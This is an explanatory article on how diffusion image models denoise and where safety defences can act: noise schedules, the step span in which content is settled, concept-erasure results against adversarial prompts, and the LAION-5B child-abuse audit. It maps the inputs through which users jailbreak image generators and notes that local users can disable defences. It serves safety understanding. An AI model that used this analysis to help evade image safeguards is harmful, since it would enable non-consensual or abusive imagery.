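# How the noising and denoising process of diffusion models can be steered toward unsafe images

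## How a diffusion model makes a picture and where a user can act on it

A diffusion model is a machine-learning system that makes images by removing noise. It begins with an array of random numbers, which would look like television static on a screen, and a neural network corrects the array a little at a time until it becomes a picture. The text-to-image generators Stable Diffusion and FLUX both work this way. The user types a description, called the prompt, which influences every correction.

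An unsafe image is one that the model's developer or the law forbids, such as sexual imagery of a real person without consent. The definition varies between developers, since one may allow anatomical nudity that another bans, but the law binds both. Some people who want unsafe images simply ask for them, while others look for an input that gets around the safeguards. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety research on diffusion models, uses the term "jailbreak" for altering a prompt or an input image to evade the safety checker and obtain unsafe content.

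Security engineers call the inputs and settings through which someone can influence a system's output its "attack surface". In an image generator, the prompt is the obvious one, but there are at least five others. Understanding what they do requires following the calculation from the start.

### Adding noise

The idea behind diffusion models came from statistical physics. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) proposed slowly destroying the structure in data with a fixed random procedure, then training a model to run the procedure backwards. Undoing a large amount of noise at once is very hard, but if each step adds only a little, a neural network can undo that step by learning the mean and spread of a bell curve. Their tests were modest, using handwritten digits and small photographs. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic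 Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) used the method to produce pictures comparable to those from the best image generators of the time, and most later work starts from their version.

The half that adds noise is the forward process. It contains nothing learned. At each step t it shrinks the image slightly and adds random noise of variance β_t. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and let β_t rise in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. Conveniently, nobody has to run the steps one by one, because they collapse into a single formula:

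x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

Here x_0 is the training image, with pixel values between −1 and 1, and ε is an array of independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1−β) up to step t. As it falls from near 1 towards 0, the mix shifts from mostly image to mostly noise. With the settings just given, it ends at about 0.00004, so by the last step the original image has been scaled by roughly 0.006 and practically nothing of it remains. The rule that sets these values is called the noise schedule, and schedules are usually compared by their signal-to-noise ratio, ᾱ_t/(1−ᾱ_t).

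### Two groups of images, one number each

A real image consists of hundreds of thousands of numbers, but one number is enough to show much of what matters about safety. Suppose that each image is a single number and that the training set has 1,000 images, with 900 of an allowed kind, all at −1, and 100 of a disallowed kind, all at +1.

Before any noise the two groups are two spikes. The forward process turns each spike into a bell curve, moves both curves towards zero and widens them. The centres lie at −√ᾱ_t and +√ᾱ_t, and both curves have a standard deviation of √(1−ᾱ_t). Counting how many images of each group lie above zero gives a feeling for how fast they run together. (The step numbers are approximate and follow from the schedule of Ho and colleagues.)

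| ᾱ_t | Step, of 1,000 | Centres | Spread | Allowed images above zero, of 900 | Disallowed images above zero, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | ±0.95 | 0.32 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 260 | ±0.71 | 0.71 | 143 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 475 | ±0.32 | 0.95 | 332 | 63 |
| 0.01 | 675 | ±0.10 | 0.99 | 414 | 54 |

At step 100, the sign of the number still identifies the group. By step 260 it no longer does, because 84 of the 100 disallowed images are still above zero but 143 allowed ones have drifted there too. At step 675, about 12 per cent of the images above zero are disallowed, compared with 10 per cent in the whole training set. All 100 disallowed images are still in the set, but a filter that looked at the noisy numbers would do little better than chance at picking them out.

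### Training the denoiser

The reverse process, which removes the noise, needs a neural network called the denoiser. Its training is a guessing game with a known answer. The training program picks an image x_0, a step t and a batch of noise ε, mixes them by the formula above, and gives the network the mixture together with the step number. The network returns a prediction of the noise, written ε_θ, where θ stands for the network's weights (the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it). The program then nudges the weights so as to reduce the squared error:

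L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The loss is averaged over images, steps and draws of noise. Ho and colleagues got this loss by simplifying a more principled one, which lowered the Fréchet inception distance on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, from 13.51 to 3.17. This distance measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The researchers also tried having the network predict the picture itself, but this gave worse samples in early experiments.

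The squared-error loss has no term for what an image depicts. A disallowed training image contributes to the loss exactly as an allowed one does, and a network that did not learn the +1 group would have a higher loss. Many different images could have produced a given noisy mixture, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of those images, weighted by how likely each one is.

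### The clean estimate and one step of denoising

If one knows the mixture and has a prediction of the noise in it, simple algebra gives a prediction of the picture:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

This is the clean estimate, the finished image as the denoiser would guess it from where things stand now. It exists at every step, including steps at which x_t itself looks like static, and a number of safeguards make use of that. It also drives the sampler of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, usually called DDIM. (They write α_t for what Ho and colleagues write as ᾱ_t, a standing trap for anyone who compares the two papers.) One deterministic DDIM step is

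x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1}·x̂_0 + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1})·ε_θ(x_t, t)

The sampler's update formula is the forward formula with the clean estimate in place of the image and the predicted noise in place of the noise. At each step, the sampler estimates the finished picture, then adds back slightly less noise than before.

In the two-group example, an ideal denoiser has learned the averages exactly. If the number is 0 halfway through, at ᾱ_t = 0.5, it is equally far from both centres. Its position therefore does not indicate the group, and only the proportions of the training set determine the clean estimate, which is 0.9·(−1) + 0.1·(+1) = −0.8. This value is an average of pictures and matches no image in the training set. In a real model, such an average looks like a blur. The predicted noise is 0.8.

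The next step is a large one, to ᾱ = 0.9. The new number is 0.95·(−0.8) + 0.32·0.8, or about −0.51. At this lower noise level the disallowed group almost never produces −0.51, so the next clean estimate is −1 to several decimal places and the process ends at an allowed image. If the number had been 1.0 at the same halfway point, the same network, weights and rule would have given a clean estimate of 0.31, then a next number of 0.64, and finally the disallowed image, +1.

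Ho and colleagues' sampling procedure adds a little fresh random noise after each correction, so one starting array can lead to different pictures on different runs. DDIM leaves out the fresh noise, so the starting array and the other inputs fully determine the result. It can also skip noise levels, because its formula doesn't require the next level to be the neighbouring one. Song and colleagues reported good samples 10 to 50 times faster than with the full chain, using the same trained network. When they changed the number of steps but kept the starting noise, the images had similar high-level features.

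Taking the randomness out of the steps does not make the outcome safer. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Yang Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) describes the whole process in continuous time and derives a deterministic path that yields the same distribution of images as the random one. In practice the match was close but imperfect. With 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, the random sampler of Ho and colleagues scored 3.24 on the Fréchet distance and the deterministic path scored 3.59. In the example, an exact deterministic sampler would still send one starting number in ten to +1, because the outcome now depends on the random starting number instead of on randomness in the steps.

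### Prompt, latent and decoder

To make the picture depend on a prompt, developers give the denoiser an extra input c, called the conditioning, so that it computes ε_θ(x_t, t, c) instead of ε_θ(x_t, t). *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design that Stable Diffusion made popular. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, the text embedding, which layers inside the denoiser use at every step through a mechanism called cross-attention. A separate network, trained beforehand, compresses each image into a much smaller array, the latent, and the noising and denoising formulas above apply to the latent instead of the pixels. After the last step, a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. The purpose was to reduce computation, since training the strongest pixel-based models took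 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. The design also affects safety, because an ordinary image filter can't check the picture until the decoder has produced pixels.

Ho and Rombach both built their denoisers as U-Nets, networks that shrink the array through a series of layers and then enlarge it again. By 2026 the field had largely moved to transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Flux-Guard* (2026), a paper on protecting faces from manipulation, describes that shift and takes as a representative open model FLUX.1, a transformer that works in a latent space and learns by rectified flow. *DiTailed* (2026) describes a further move to transformers that process the text and the image jointly. Not all models use a latent space. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) cites HiDream-O1-Image, a 2026 model whose developers call it a "pixel-level unified transformer".

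Rectified flow differs from older diffusion models mainly in its schedule. It mixes image and noise along a straight line, x_t = (1−t)·x_0 + t·ε, with t running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity v = ε − x_0 instead of the noise. The clean estimate becomes x_t − t·v. At t = 0.5 the two groups of the example have their centres at ±0.5 and a spread of 0.5, so they overlap exactly as much as in the row for ᾱ_t = 0.5. The arithmetic therefore carries over from the older models to the newer ones, but measurements may not, because text enters a joint transformer differently than it enters a U-Net. A defence tested on one needs to be tested again on the other.

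### Who controls which input

Each thing a person can change when generating an image has its own place in the formulas. Who can change it depends on where the model runs. The operator of a hosted service runs the program on its own computers and users send requests, while someone who downloads the model runs everything.

| Input | Where it enters | Hosted service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
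| Prompt | The conditioning c | The user writes it; the operator can refuse or rewrite it | User |
| Guidance settings | How strongly the prompt bends each prediction | Operator, unless it offers the setting | User |
| Starting noise | The first array, x_T | Operator, unless it lets users pick a seed | User |
| Starting or reference image | A starting image, partly noised, replaces x_T; a reference image joins the conditioning | The user, where the service takes uploads; the operator can screen them | User |
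| Number of steps | The list of noise levels that the sampler visits | Operator, unless it offers the setting | User |
| Model weights | θ | Operator | User, who can also retrain them |

The seed is a number from which the program generates the starting noise, so anyone with the same seed, model and settings can reproduce the same picture. Using fewer steps makes generation faster, but when the number gets small it also changes the result. In the example, a sampler that jumped from almost pure noise to the end in one step would return something close to −0.8 whatever the starting number, a blend of the two groups that belongs to neither.

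Users control even the prompt less directly than it appears. The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy*, from February 2026, shows a travel poster made with an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A language model had expanded a short input into the long, detailed prompt behind the poster. In a service built like that, the operator partly determines the words that reach the text encoder and can remove content at that stage, but it also has to check a second model's output.

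Wei and colleagues sort attackers by access. A black-box attacker sees only the finished images. A gray-box attacker can also extract the denoiser's intermediate output at each step. A white-box attacker has the weights, the architecture and the code, which the survey describes as common in the open-source community. The scheme is useful but a little coarse, because it classifies attackers mainly by what they can see, while the table is organized by what a user can set. A hosted service that hides its weights but lets the user choose the seed and the guidance doesn't fit any of the three categories very well, so two black-box results can involve quite different amounts of control.

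A gaming computer is enough to put a user in the right-hand column of the table. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, from September 2026, describes a downloadable image model with 7 billion parameters that runs on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card several years old. The model accepts up to ten reference images, and one advertised use is to take a photograph of a person and show that person in other clothes. It scored 60.2 on Alibaba's own benchmark, against 59.82 for Google's hosted Nano Banana 2.0. On the public leaderboard AI Arena, it scored 1,228, behind Nano Banana 2.0 at 1,260 and OpenAI's best image model at 1,423. Neither comparison is independent, because Alibaba also runs AI Arena, as The Decoder pointed out. Even allowing for considerable bias in the scores, the model is of respectable quality, and the person running it controls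 every input.

The operator of a hosted service can place a defence at any row of the table. It can screen the prompt, cap the guidance, check the uploaded photograph or inspect the generated picture before releasing it. Someone who has downloaded a model can switch off any defence outside the weights. That leaves only the protection the developer built into the weights, and the user can retrain the weights too.

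## What the noise schedule destroys, and when the content is settled

The signal-to-noise ratio, ᾱ/(1−ᾱ), is 1 when a mixture holds equal parts of image and noise. It is a better scale for comparing models than the step count because it doesn't depend on how a developer numbers the steps. The table gives this ratio for three schedules. Ho and colleagues increased β_t linearly, while Stable Diffusion's schedule increases the square root of β_t linearly, from √0.00085 to √0.012. Rectified flow has no β_t, but it mixes image and noise linearly, which gives a ratio of (1−t)²/t².

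| ᾱ | Signal-to-noise ratio | Step of 1,000, Ho and colleagues | Step of 1,000, Stable Diffusion | t in rectified flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 100 | 95 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 260 | 355 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 475 | 675 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 675 | 935 | 0.91 |

Stable Diffusion's schedule destroys the image more slowly than the older schedule. At step 475 its signal-to-noise ratio is still about 0.45, four times the older schedule's value, so a step number indicates how much of the image remains only if the schedule is known. The step numbers are calculated from the formulas and are approximate.

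### The image left over at the last step

The schedules also end in different places. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, worked out the final training mixture of Stable Diffusion:

x_T = 0.068265·x_0 + 0.997667·ε

Multiplying the schedule's 1,000 factors confirms this. ᾱ_T is about 0.00466 (its square root is 0.0683), so the final signal-to-noise ratio is 0.0047, more than 100 times the final ratio of 0.00004 in Ho and colleagues' schedule.

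In a single latent value, so small a remnant is practically invisible. Across all the values it is not, because averaging cancels much of the noise. For two images a and b, the noisy versions form two clouds, and the distance between the centres of the clouds, counted in standard deviations of the noise, is

separation = ‖a − b‖ · √(ᾱ/(1−ᾱ))

where ‖a − b‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences between the images.

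Stable Diffusion's usual latent for a 512-pixel picture has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values. Suppose every value is 0.1 above average in a bright picture and 0.1 below average in a dark one. (Real latents don't track brightness equally in all four channels, so this only indicates the scale.) At the last noising step, the two pictures are separated by only 0.014 standard deviations in any one value. Across the whole latent, the original pictures are 0.2 × √16,384 = 25.6 apart, which leaves a separation of 1.75 standard deviations at the last step. Averaging the noisy values would therefore be enough to tell bright from dark about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent on the schedule of Ho and colleagues.

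During training, the denoiser learns to use this leftover average. Generation starts from pure noise, whose average is close to zero, so the denoiser steers toward a picture of medium brightness. Lin and colleagues observed this in Stable Diffusion up to version 2.1, which failed even when asked simply for a solid black image. Some sampling software widened the mismatch between training and generation. With 10 sampling steps, the official DDIM code began at step 901 instead of 1,000, and the training mixtures at step 901 contained even more of the image.

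Their remedy has four parts. They rescale the schedule so that √ᾱ falls to exactly 0 at the last step, and they start the sampler at that step. Third, they train the network to predict v = √ᾱ·ε − √(1−ᾱ)·x_0 instead of the noise. When the input is pure noise, a network that predicts noise can copy its input, and the formula for the clean estimate would divide by zero. At the last step, v is the image with its sign reversed. (Rectified flow's velocity is also written v but has a different formula.) Fourth, they correct guidance to prevent over-exposed pictures.

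Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1-base with all four changes and trained a reference model on the same data without them. The corrected model had a Fréchet distance of 21.66, down from the reference model's 22.96, and could produce very dark and very bright pictures. Because the two models differ in all four changes, the scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from the schedule.

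Later developers adopted the idea. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) describes training with noise at up to 20,000 times the scale of the image, though its tests suggested that about 136 to 317 times was enough for images of 832 by 1,216 pixels. Stable Diffusion's original schedule ends at only 14.6 times. A larger image needs more noise to hide the same shift in brightness, because averaging over more values cancels out more of the noise.

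In theory, rectified flow doesn't need this repair, because its mixture at t = 1 contains no image. The velocity that the network is trained to predict still depends on the image, so there is something to learn even at that point. The best prediction is the noise minus the average image for the prompt, which makes the clean estimate equal to that average, or −0.8 in the two-group example. Lin and colleagues saw the same behavior in their corrected model. Its first prediction was almost identical whatever the starting noise, and differences appeared only from the second step. Examining the first prediction of such a model therefore gives a safeguard information about the prompt but none about the particular picture to come.

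The leftover signal is unlikely to carry much that would make an image unsafe. Suppose a small detail changes 100 latent values by 0.2 each. The versions with and without it are then a distance of 2 apart. At Stable Diffusion's last step that distance shrinks to 0.14, which allows a correct guess about which version was noised 53 per cent of the time. The signal that survives consists of broad averages. The leak matters to safety mainly because the denoiser uses those averages in the starting noise as information about the image, so the starting noise influences the result. A safeguard trained on noised photographs would also receive slightly different inputs in use than in training.

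### When the choice between groups falls

In the running example, the allowed and disallowed groups start 2 apart. After noising, the distance between them is 2√(ᾱ/(1−ᾱ)) standard deviations of the noise, which is 0.67 at ᾱ = 0.1, 2 at ᾱ = 0.5 and 6 at ᾱ = 0.9.

Suppose a sampler that adds fresh noise after each correction has reached the centre of the disallowed curve. With an ideal denoiser, its chance of finishing at the disallowed image is 12 per cent when ᾱ is 0.1, barely above the group's 10 per cent share of the training set. The chance is 45 per cent at ᾱ = 0.5 and almost 100 per cent at ᾱ = 0.9. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the outcome is almost entirely settled between steps 475 and 100, and the last 100 steps only refine the image.

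Generation settles big differences between images before small ones. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, the bright and dark pictures go from a separation of 2 to a separation of 6 between about steps 980 and 760, near the beginning of generation. For the small detail in 100 latent values, the same change happens between about steps 355 and 95. So an image's content does not become fixed all at once. A defence that acts before the relevant steps has to predict what will appear, and one that acts after them has to move the image out of a group it already belongs to.

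### Theories of the critical span

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analysed nearly the same example, with images at −1 and +1, but gave the two equal shares. Early in the run, the average correction pulls every number back towards the middle, and random fluctuations fade. When √ᾱ reaches about 0.644 (ᾱ ≈ 0.41), the middle becomes unstable. A small fluctuation then grows until the number approaches one of the images, and the number returns to that same image after any later fluctuations. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking.

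Raya and Ambrogioni tested the idea on models trained on five sets of small images, by feeding in pure noise at a later step than usual. Skipping the early steps made little difference to image quality up to a certain point, after which quality dropped sharply. That fits the theory, but these models took no prompts, so the test can't show when a prompt affects the image.

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, extended the analysis to data with very many dimensions. They predict that an image's class is settled during denoising at about ᾱ = 1/Λ, where Λ is the variance of the training set along the direction in which its images differ most. Λ was 3.05 for a set of 16-pixel images and 60.5 for a set of 64-pixel images. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the predicted point is around step 330 for the smaller images and step 635, much earlier in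 the run, for the larger ones.

To check the prediction, Biroli and colleagues stopped the sampler partway, copied the noisy image and let the two copies continue with independent noise. If the copies usually end in the same class, the class was already settled when the image was copied. They ran this test on pairs of classes, such as pandas and seashores, and used a separate classifier to label the final images. Agreement between the copies rose from 50 per cent, the level expected by chance, to nearly 100 per cent around the predicted time on all five datasets.

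The theory assumes two well-separated classes and a denoiser that has learned its training set exactly. The second assumption is less worrying because the experiments used real networks, but two hand-picked classes cover far less than a public image generator can draw. Biroli and colleagues also argue that the timing holds for deterministic samplers, since these pass through the same sequence of noisy distributions. In these samplers, the starting noise fixes the outcome, and the span marks where the paths to different classes move apart.

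*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) proves a related result without relying on approximations from physics. The procedure adds noise to a finished image and then denoises it. The result is almost the same image if only a little noise was added, and could be any image if a lot was. At intermediate noise levels, a brown cat may come back as a cat of another colour. This range starts at the noise level where brown cats can no longer be distinguished from other cats, and ends where cats start to become hard to distinguish from other subjects.

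In the proof, the start of the window depends mainly on the logarithm of the distance between cats, and the end depends mainly on the logarithm of the distance from the cats to the nearest non-cat. This agrees with the separation formula, because √ᾱ shrinks exponentially with the time used in the proof, so doubling a difference between images lets it survive for a fixed extra time. If the cats differ more from one another than from other animals, there may be no window.

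The theorem assumes a perfect denoiser and data made up of distinct, compact clusters, each with a density that falls off at least as fast as a bell curve. Li and Chen point out that it doesn't cover features that vary gradually, such as colour. The same must be true of much that safety rules try to regulate. Partial nudity and the severity of an injury vary by degrees, so the theorem doesn't identify a sharp moment when they are settled.

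*Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same phases when the data are discrete symbols instead of continuous numbers. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) studies two kinds of data diffused together and finds that coupling them splits the moment of commitment in two. The second result doesn't apply directly to an ordinary text-to-image model, which adds noise only to the picture, but a defence built around one window may not transfer to a system that generates, say, pictures and sound together.

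### How the prompt's influence changes over the steps

The prompt mainly influences the early denoising steps, according to two sources cited in *SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025): work by Yi and colleagues, and eDiff-I, an image generator that Balaji and colleagues presented in 2022. In the later steps, the denoiser fills in detail from the picture that has already formed. Yu and Moon built a safety guidance method on this observation. It estimates the risk of a prompt over the first 10 of 50 steps, then steers strongly, and later eases off.

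Li and Chen's experiments with Stable Diffusion 2.1 give a rough idea of how early in denoising an image's content is settled. They generated 250 pictures of cars, added noise to each and denoised it again, using a scale of 500 steps on which 500 is pure noise. An automatic classifier compared the new picture with the old one. The share of pictures that kept their background fell by 25 per cent between steps 480 and 490, and agreement on the size of the car fell by 15 per cent between steps 470 and 490. Colour changed more gradually, mostly between steps 450 and 470. In a second experiment, with 200 portraits of laboratory technicians and a scale of 100 steps, agreement on the person's apparent gender dropped from over 80 per cent to roughly 50 per cent between steps 80 and 84.

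Generation runs through these scales in reverse, so the background is largely fixed within the first 20 of 500 steps, and apparent gender within the first fifth of the run. If the steps are evenly spaced on Stable Diffusion's schedule, the signal-to-noise ratio is below 0.01 when the background is settled and about 0.03 when gender is settled. The schedule ends at 0.0047, so the background is settled when the ratio is close to that of the leftover signal Lin and colleagues found. The experiments, which Li and Chen call preliminary, used only two prompts and one model, and the software that labeled the images makes mistakes.

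In *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps on a prompt for nudity and replaced the prompt with the null prompt at various points. Even when only the first five steps had used the original prompt, the finished picture could still show explicit nudity. When they switched at step 31 or 41, the picture looked much like one made with the original prompt throughout. A nudity detector's score kept rising after the switch.

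This happens because the denoiser averages the likely pictures. Once the prompted steps have shifted the latent towards nudity, that average shifts too, even under the null prompt, and each further step strengthens the shift. In the two-group example, a number at 1.0 halfway through still went on to the disallowed image without any prompt.

Zhang and colleagues show this effect for a single prompt and don't measure how common it is. It is still a problem for a service that monitors the run and responds to unsafe content by withdrawing the prompt. By the time the service can detect that content, the denoiser may no longer depend on the prompt, so the service would have to stop the run or actively steer it away from the content.

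### Erasing a concept at selected steps

Results like these suggest that a defence should concentrate on the beginning of the run. Zhang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about concept erasure, which changes the model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. They argue that the early steps establish broad structure shared by many pictures, while the details that identify a concept emerge later. Training the model to avoid the concept at early steps would then damage the shared structure when there is still little of the concept to remove.

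A preliminary test with an older erasure method, ESD, supports the claim about damage. When Zhang and colleagues restricted ESD's training to the first 70 per cent of the steps, it removed 90.4 per cent of detected nudity, slightly more than the 88.2 per cent it removed with training on all steps. But the Fréchet distance on ordinary prompts rose from 15.4 to 69.7, so the model became much worse at drawing other things. Restricting the training to the last 70 per cent kept the distance at 15.2 and removed 85.9 per cent of detected nudity.

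They then used their own method to compare different spans on 931 prompts from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. "Nudity removed" is the drop in the number of exposed body regions that a detector found, and "attack success" is the share of adversarial prompts that still produced nudity.

| Steps trained | Nudity removed | Attack success | Fréchet distance |
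|---|---|---|---|
| First 70 per cent | 91.1% | 59.8% | 15.6 |
| All | 96.0% | 54.5% | 18.8 |
| Last 80 per cent | 96.1% | 48.1% | 14.3 |
| Last 70 per cent | 96.5% | 47.2% | 14.1 |
| Last 60 per cent | 79.7% | 85.3% | 15.7 |

The big drop in attack success is between the last two rows. Training on the last 70 per cent instead of the last 60 adds only about five of the 50 sampling steps, roughly the 15th to the 20th, and cuts attack success from 85 to 47 per cent. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, the signal-to-noise ratio at those steps is between about 0.09 and 0.19. They come well after the model has settled the background in Li and Chen's experiment, and well before the fine detail is complete.

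Zhang and colleagues overstate the case against training on the early steps. When they trained on a middle span that stopped before the end, attack success rose to 89.3 per cent. They conclude that erasure has to continue to the last step, because otherwise the model rebuilds the concept at the end. But training on the first 70 per cent of steps also leaves out the end, and attack success there was only 59.8 per cent. The early steps must therefore contribute something, even if including them reduces image quality.

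Some of the benefit also comes from the order of training. Changing an early step alters the latents that reach later ones, which can make earlier training on those later steps useless. Zhang and colleagues therefore work through the span in sequence and gradually move its starting point towards the end of the run. When they picked steps at random, their method removed 92.9 per cent of nudity instead of 96.5. The difference is clearer with ESD, where limiting the method to the last 70 per cent of steps raised attack success from 73.7 to 80.9 per cent, while adding the full ordered scheme lowered it to 62.7.

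Zhang and colleagues also say that the best span differs from one concept to another. They started the span at step 15 of 50 for nudity, objects and individual people, and at step 25 for artistic styles. A later start for style is plausible, since brushwork is fine texture. However, the published comparison of spans covers only nudity, and the training for styles changed a different part of the network. The claim that each concept has its own best span therefore rests mostly on the settings they chose, and someone erasing another concept, such as graphic violence, would have to find the span by experiment.

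The early and late findings are compatible because the first few steps can determine what will appear if nobody interferes, but a strong enough intervention can still remove it later. Yu and Moon's defence starts steering only after the tenth of 50 steps, when the model has probably settled background, size and apparent gender, yet it more than halved the rate of unsafe images on I2P. A late intervention can remove nudity while keeping the person, but it can change less when the composition itself is the problem.

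Other work on erasure also favours the later steps. Carter (2025), in *TRACE*, describes an earlier method called ANT, which keeps the early predictions close to the original model's and pushes away from the concept later. Carter's own method does something similar and also edits the layers that read the prompt. Carter reports that it beats ANT and several others, including on the rectified-flow model FLUX. This would be the most useful result here for current models, but it comes from a single-author preprint and needs independent confirmation. Zhang and colleagues' comparison also gives a reason for caution about late editing itself. ANT removed 99.9 per cent of nudity, but its Fréchet distance was worse, at 25.4 against 15.4 for plain ESD.

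A defence tied to step numbers also has to be recalculated whenever the schedule or the sampler changes. After 10 of 50 even steps, Stable Diffusion is at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.04, while a rectified-flow model with evenly spaced times is at 0.06. Cutting the number of steps has a much larger effect. A rectified-flow sampler with four even steps evaluates the network at ratios of 0, 0.11, 1 and 9, so in the two-group example the whole choice falls within two or three evaluations. A safeguard that spends its first 10 steps estimating the risk cannot be used in such a short run.

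## What the denoiser learned from its training images

The noise schedule determines when a picture settles into one group of images or another. The group it tends towards depends on the averages the denoiser learned in training, which depend on how many images of each kind the training set contained.

### Why squared error produces an average

Take one fixed noisy array x_t. Let w_i be the probability that training image x_i was its source, and g the network's single guess at the clean image, which is equivalent to a guess at the noise. The expected squared error is

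Σ w_i·‖x_i − g‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives g = Σ w_i·x_i, a weighted average of the training images. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) derives the ideal denoiser this way, and *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) notes that the loss has no other global minimum. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each image is proportional to

n_i · exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t·x_i‖² / (2(1−ᾱ_t)))

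where n_i is the number of copies of the image in the training set. The exponential is large when the image, shrunk as the forward process would shrink it, lies close to x_t. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) splits the weight into the same two factors, with a density in place of the count.

The table gives the average in the two-group example at ᾱ = 0.5. The middle column uses the original training set, where 10 per cent of the images are disallowed and placed at +1. The other two columns change only that share.

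| Noisy value | Clean estimate, 50% disallowed | Clean estimate, 10% disallowed | Clean estimate, 1% disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.61 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.80 | −0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | −0.37 | −0.92 |
| 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.31 | −0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.77 | −0.17 |

A noisy value of 1.0 leads to an estimate of 0.89, 0.31 or −0.71, depending only on what else was in the training set. The two groups become equally likely at a noisy value of 0 in the first column, 0.78 in the second and 1.62 in the third. Making disallowed images rarer therefore raises the noisy value needed to reach them, but a high enough value still reaches them as long as any remain.

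The estimate is most sensitive to changes in the noisy value near that balance point. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), a physics paper, shows that the ideal denoiser's sensitivity to its input equals the remaining uncertainty about the clean image, multiplied by √ᾱ/(1−ᾱ). With 10 per cent disallowed images, raising a noisy value of 0.78 by 0.1 raises the clean estimate by about 0.14. The same increase from −0.5 raises it by only about 0.017.

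A prompt changes which images the denoiser averages. During training the network receives each noised image with its caption, so its best prediction is the average of the training images that fit both. Suppose disallowed images make up 10 per cent of the training set, but a certain phrase appears in the captions of 60 disallowed images and 20 allowed ones. Given that phrase, an ideal denoiser would produce disallowed images 75 per cent of the time. The overall share of a kind of image is therefore a poor guide to how often a particular prompt will produce it.

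### What LAION-5B contained

Much of the evidence on training sets concerns LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION compiled from Common Crawl, a public index of the web. It has more than 5.85 billion entries, which LAION stresses are links to images with accompanying text, not the images themselves. According to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022), Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on the English part, over 2.32 billion pairs, and then on selected subsets. LAION had labeled potentially inappropriate images but left them in so that researchers could study them, and Stable Diffusion's developers also kept them in.

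Schramowski and colleagues checked whether associations in the data carried over to the model. For one neutral phrase about Japanese people, they retrieved the 100 closest images in the dataset, and 90 per cent showed explicit nudity. The average over 50 countries was 22 per cent. They then had Stable Diffusion generate 100 pictures for each country. More than 75 per cent of those for Japan were nude, against an average of 35 per cent. Japan stood out in both the data and the output, as expected from a denoiser that learns a conditional average. The percentages differ, but they need not match, because the 100 nearest images are only a rough sample of what the model learned about a phrase.

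Fortune (2023) reported that Google decided in 2022 not to release Imagen, a model it had built on a LAION dataset, after an audit of the dataset found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

The most serious audit was Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023), which searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on behalf of the Stanford Internet Observatory. Thiel mainly compared digital fingerprints of images with databases of known abuse material, so nobody on the team had to view any. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the matches to child-protection organizations, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible. Thiel also used classifiers and similarity searches to find candidates that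 were not yet in the databases.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the audit found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and that outside parties validated 1,008 of them. The audit examined more than 32 million entries, roughly half a per cent of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), which quoted the researchers as calling their count "a significant undercount".

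LAION withdrew the dataset at once and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. To make it, LAION compared the dataset's entries with about 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organizations and more from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report (LAION, 2024). A stricter edition, which also drops most other sexual content, leaves out 176 million pairs, or 3.04 per cent of the original.

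LAION says that 2,236 is an upper limit, because many of the links were probably dead, and that the figure refutes claims of many thousands. But fingerprints can only identify images already catalogued, so the limit applies only to known material. LAION concedes that current filters cannot guarantee a web-scale dataset free of CSAM.

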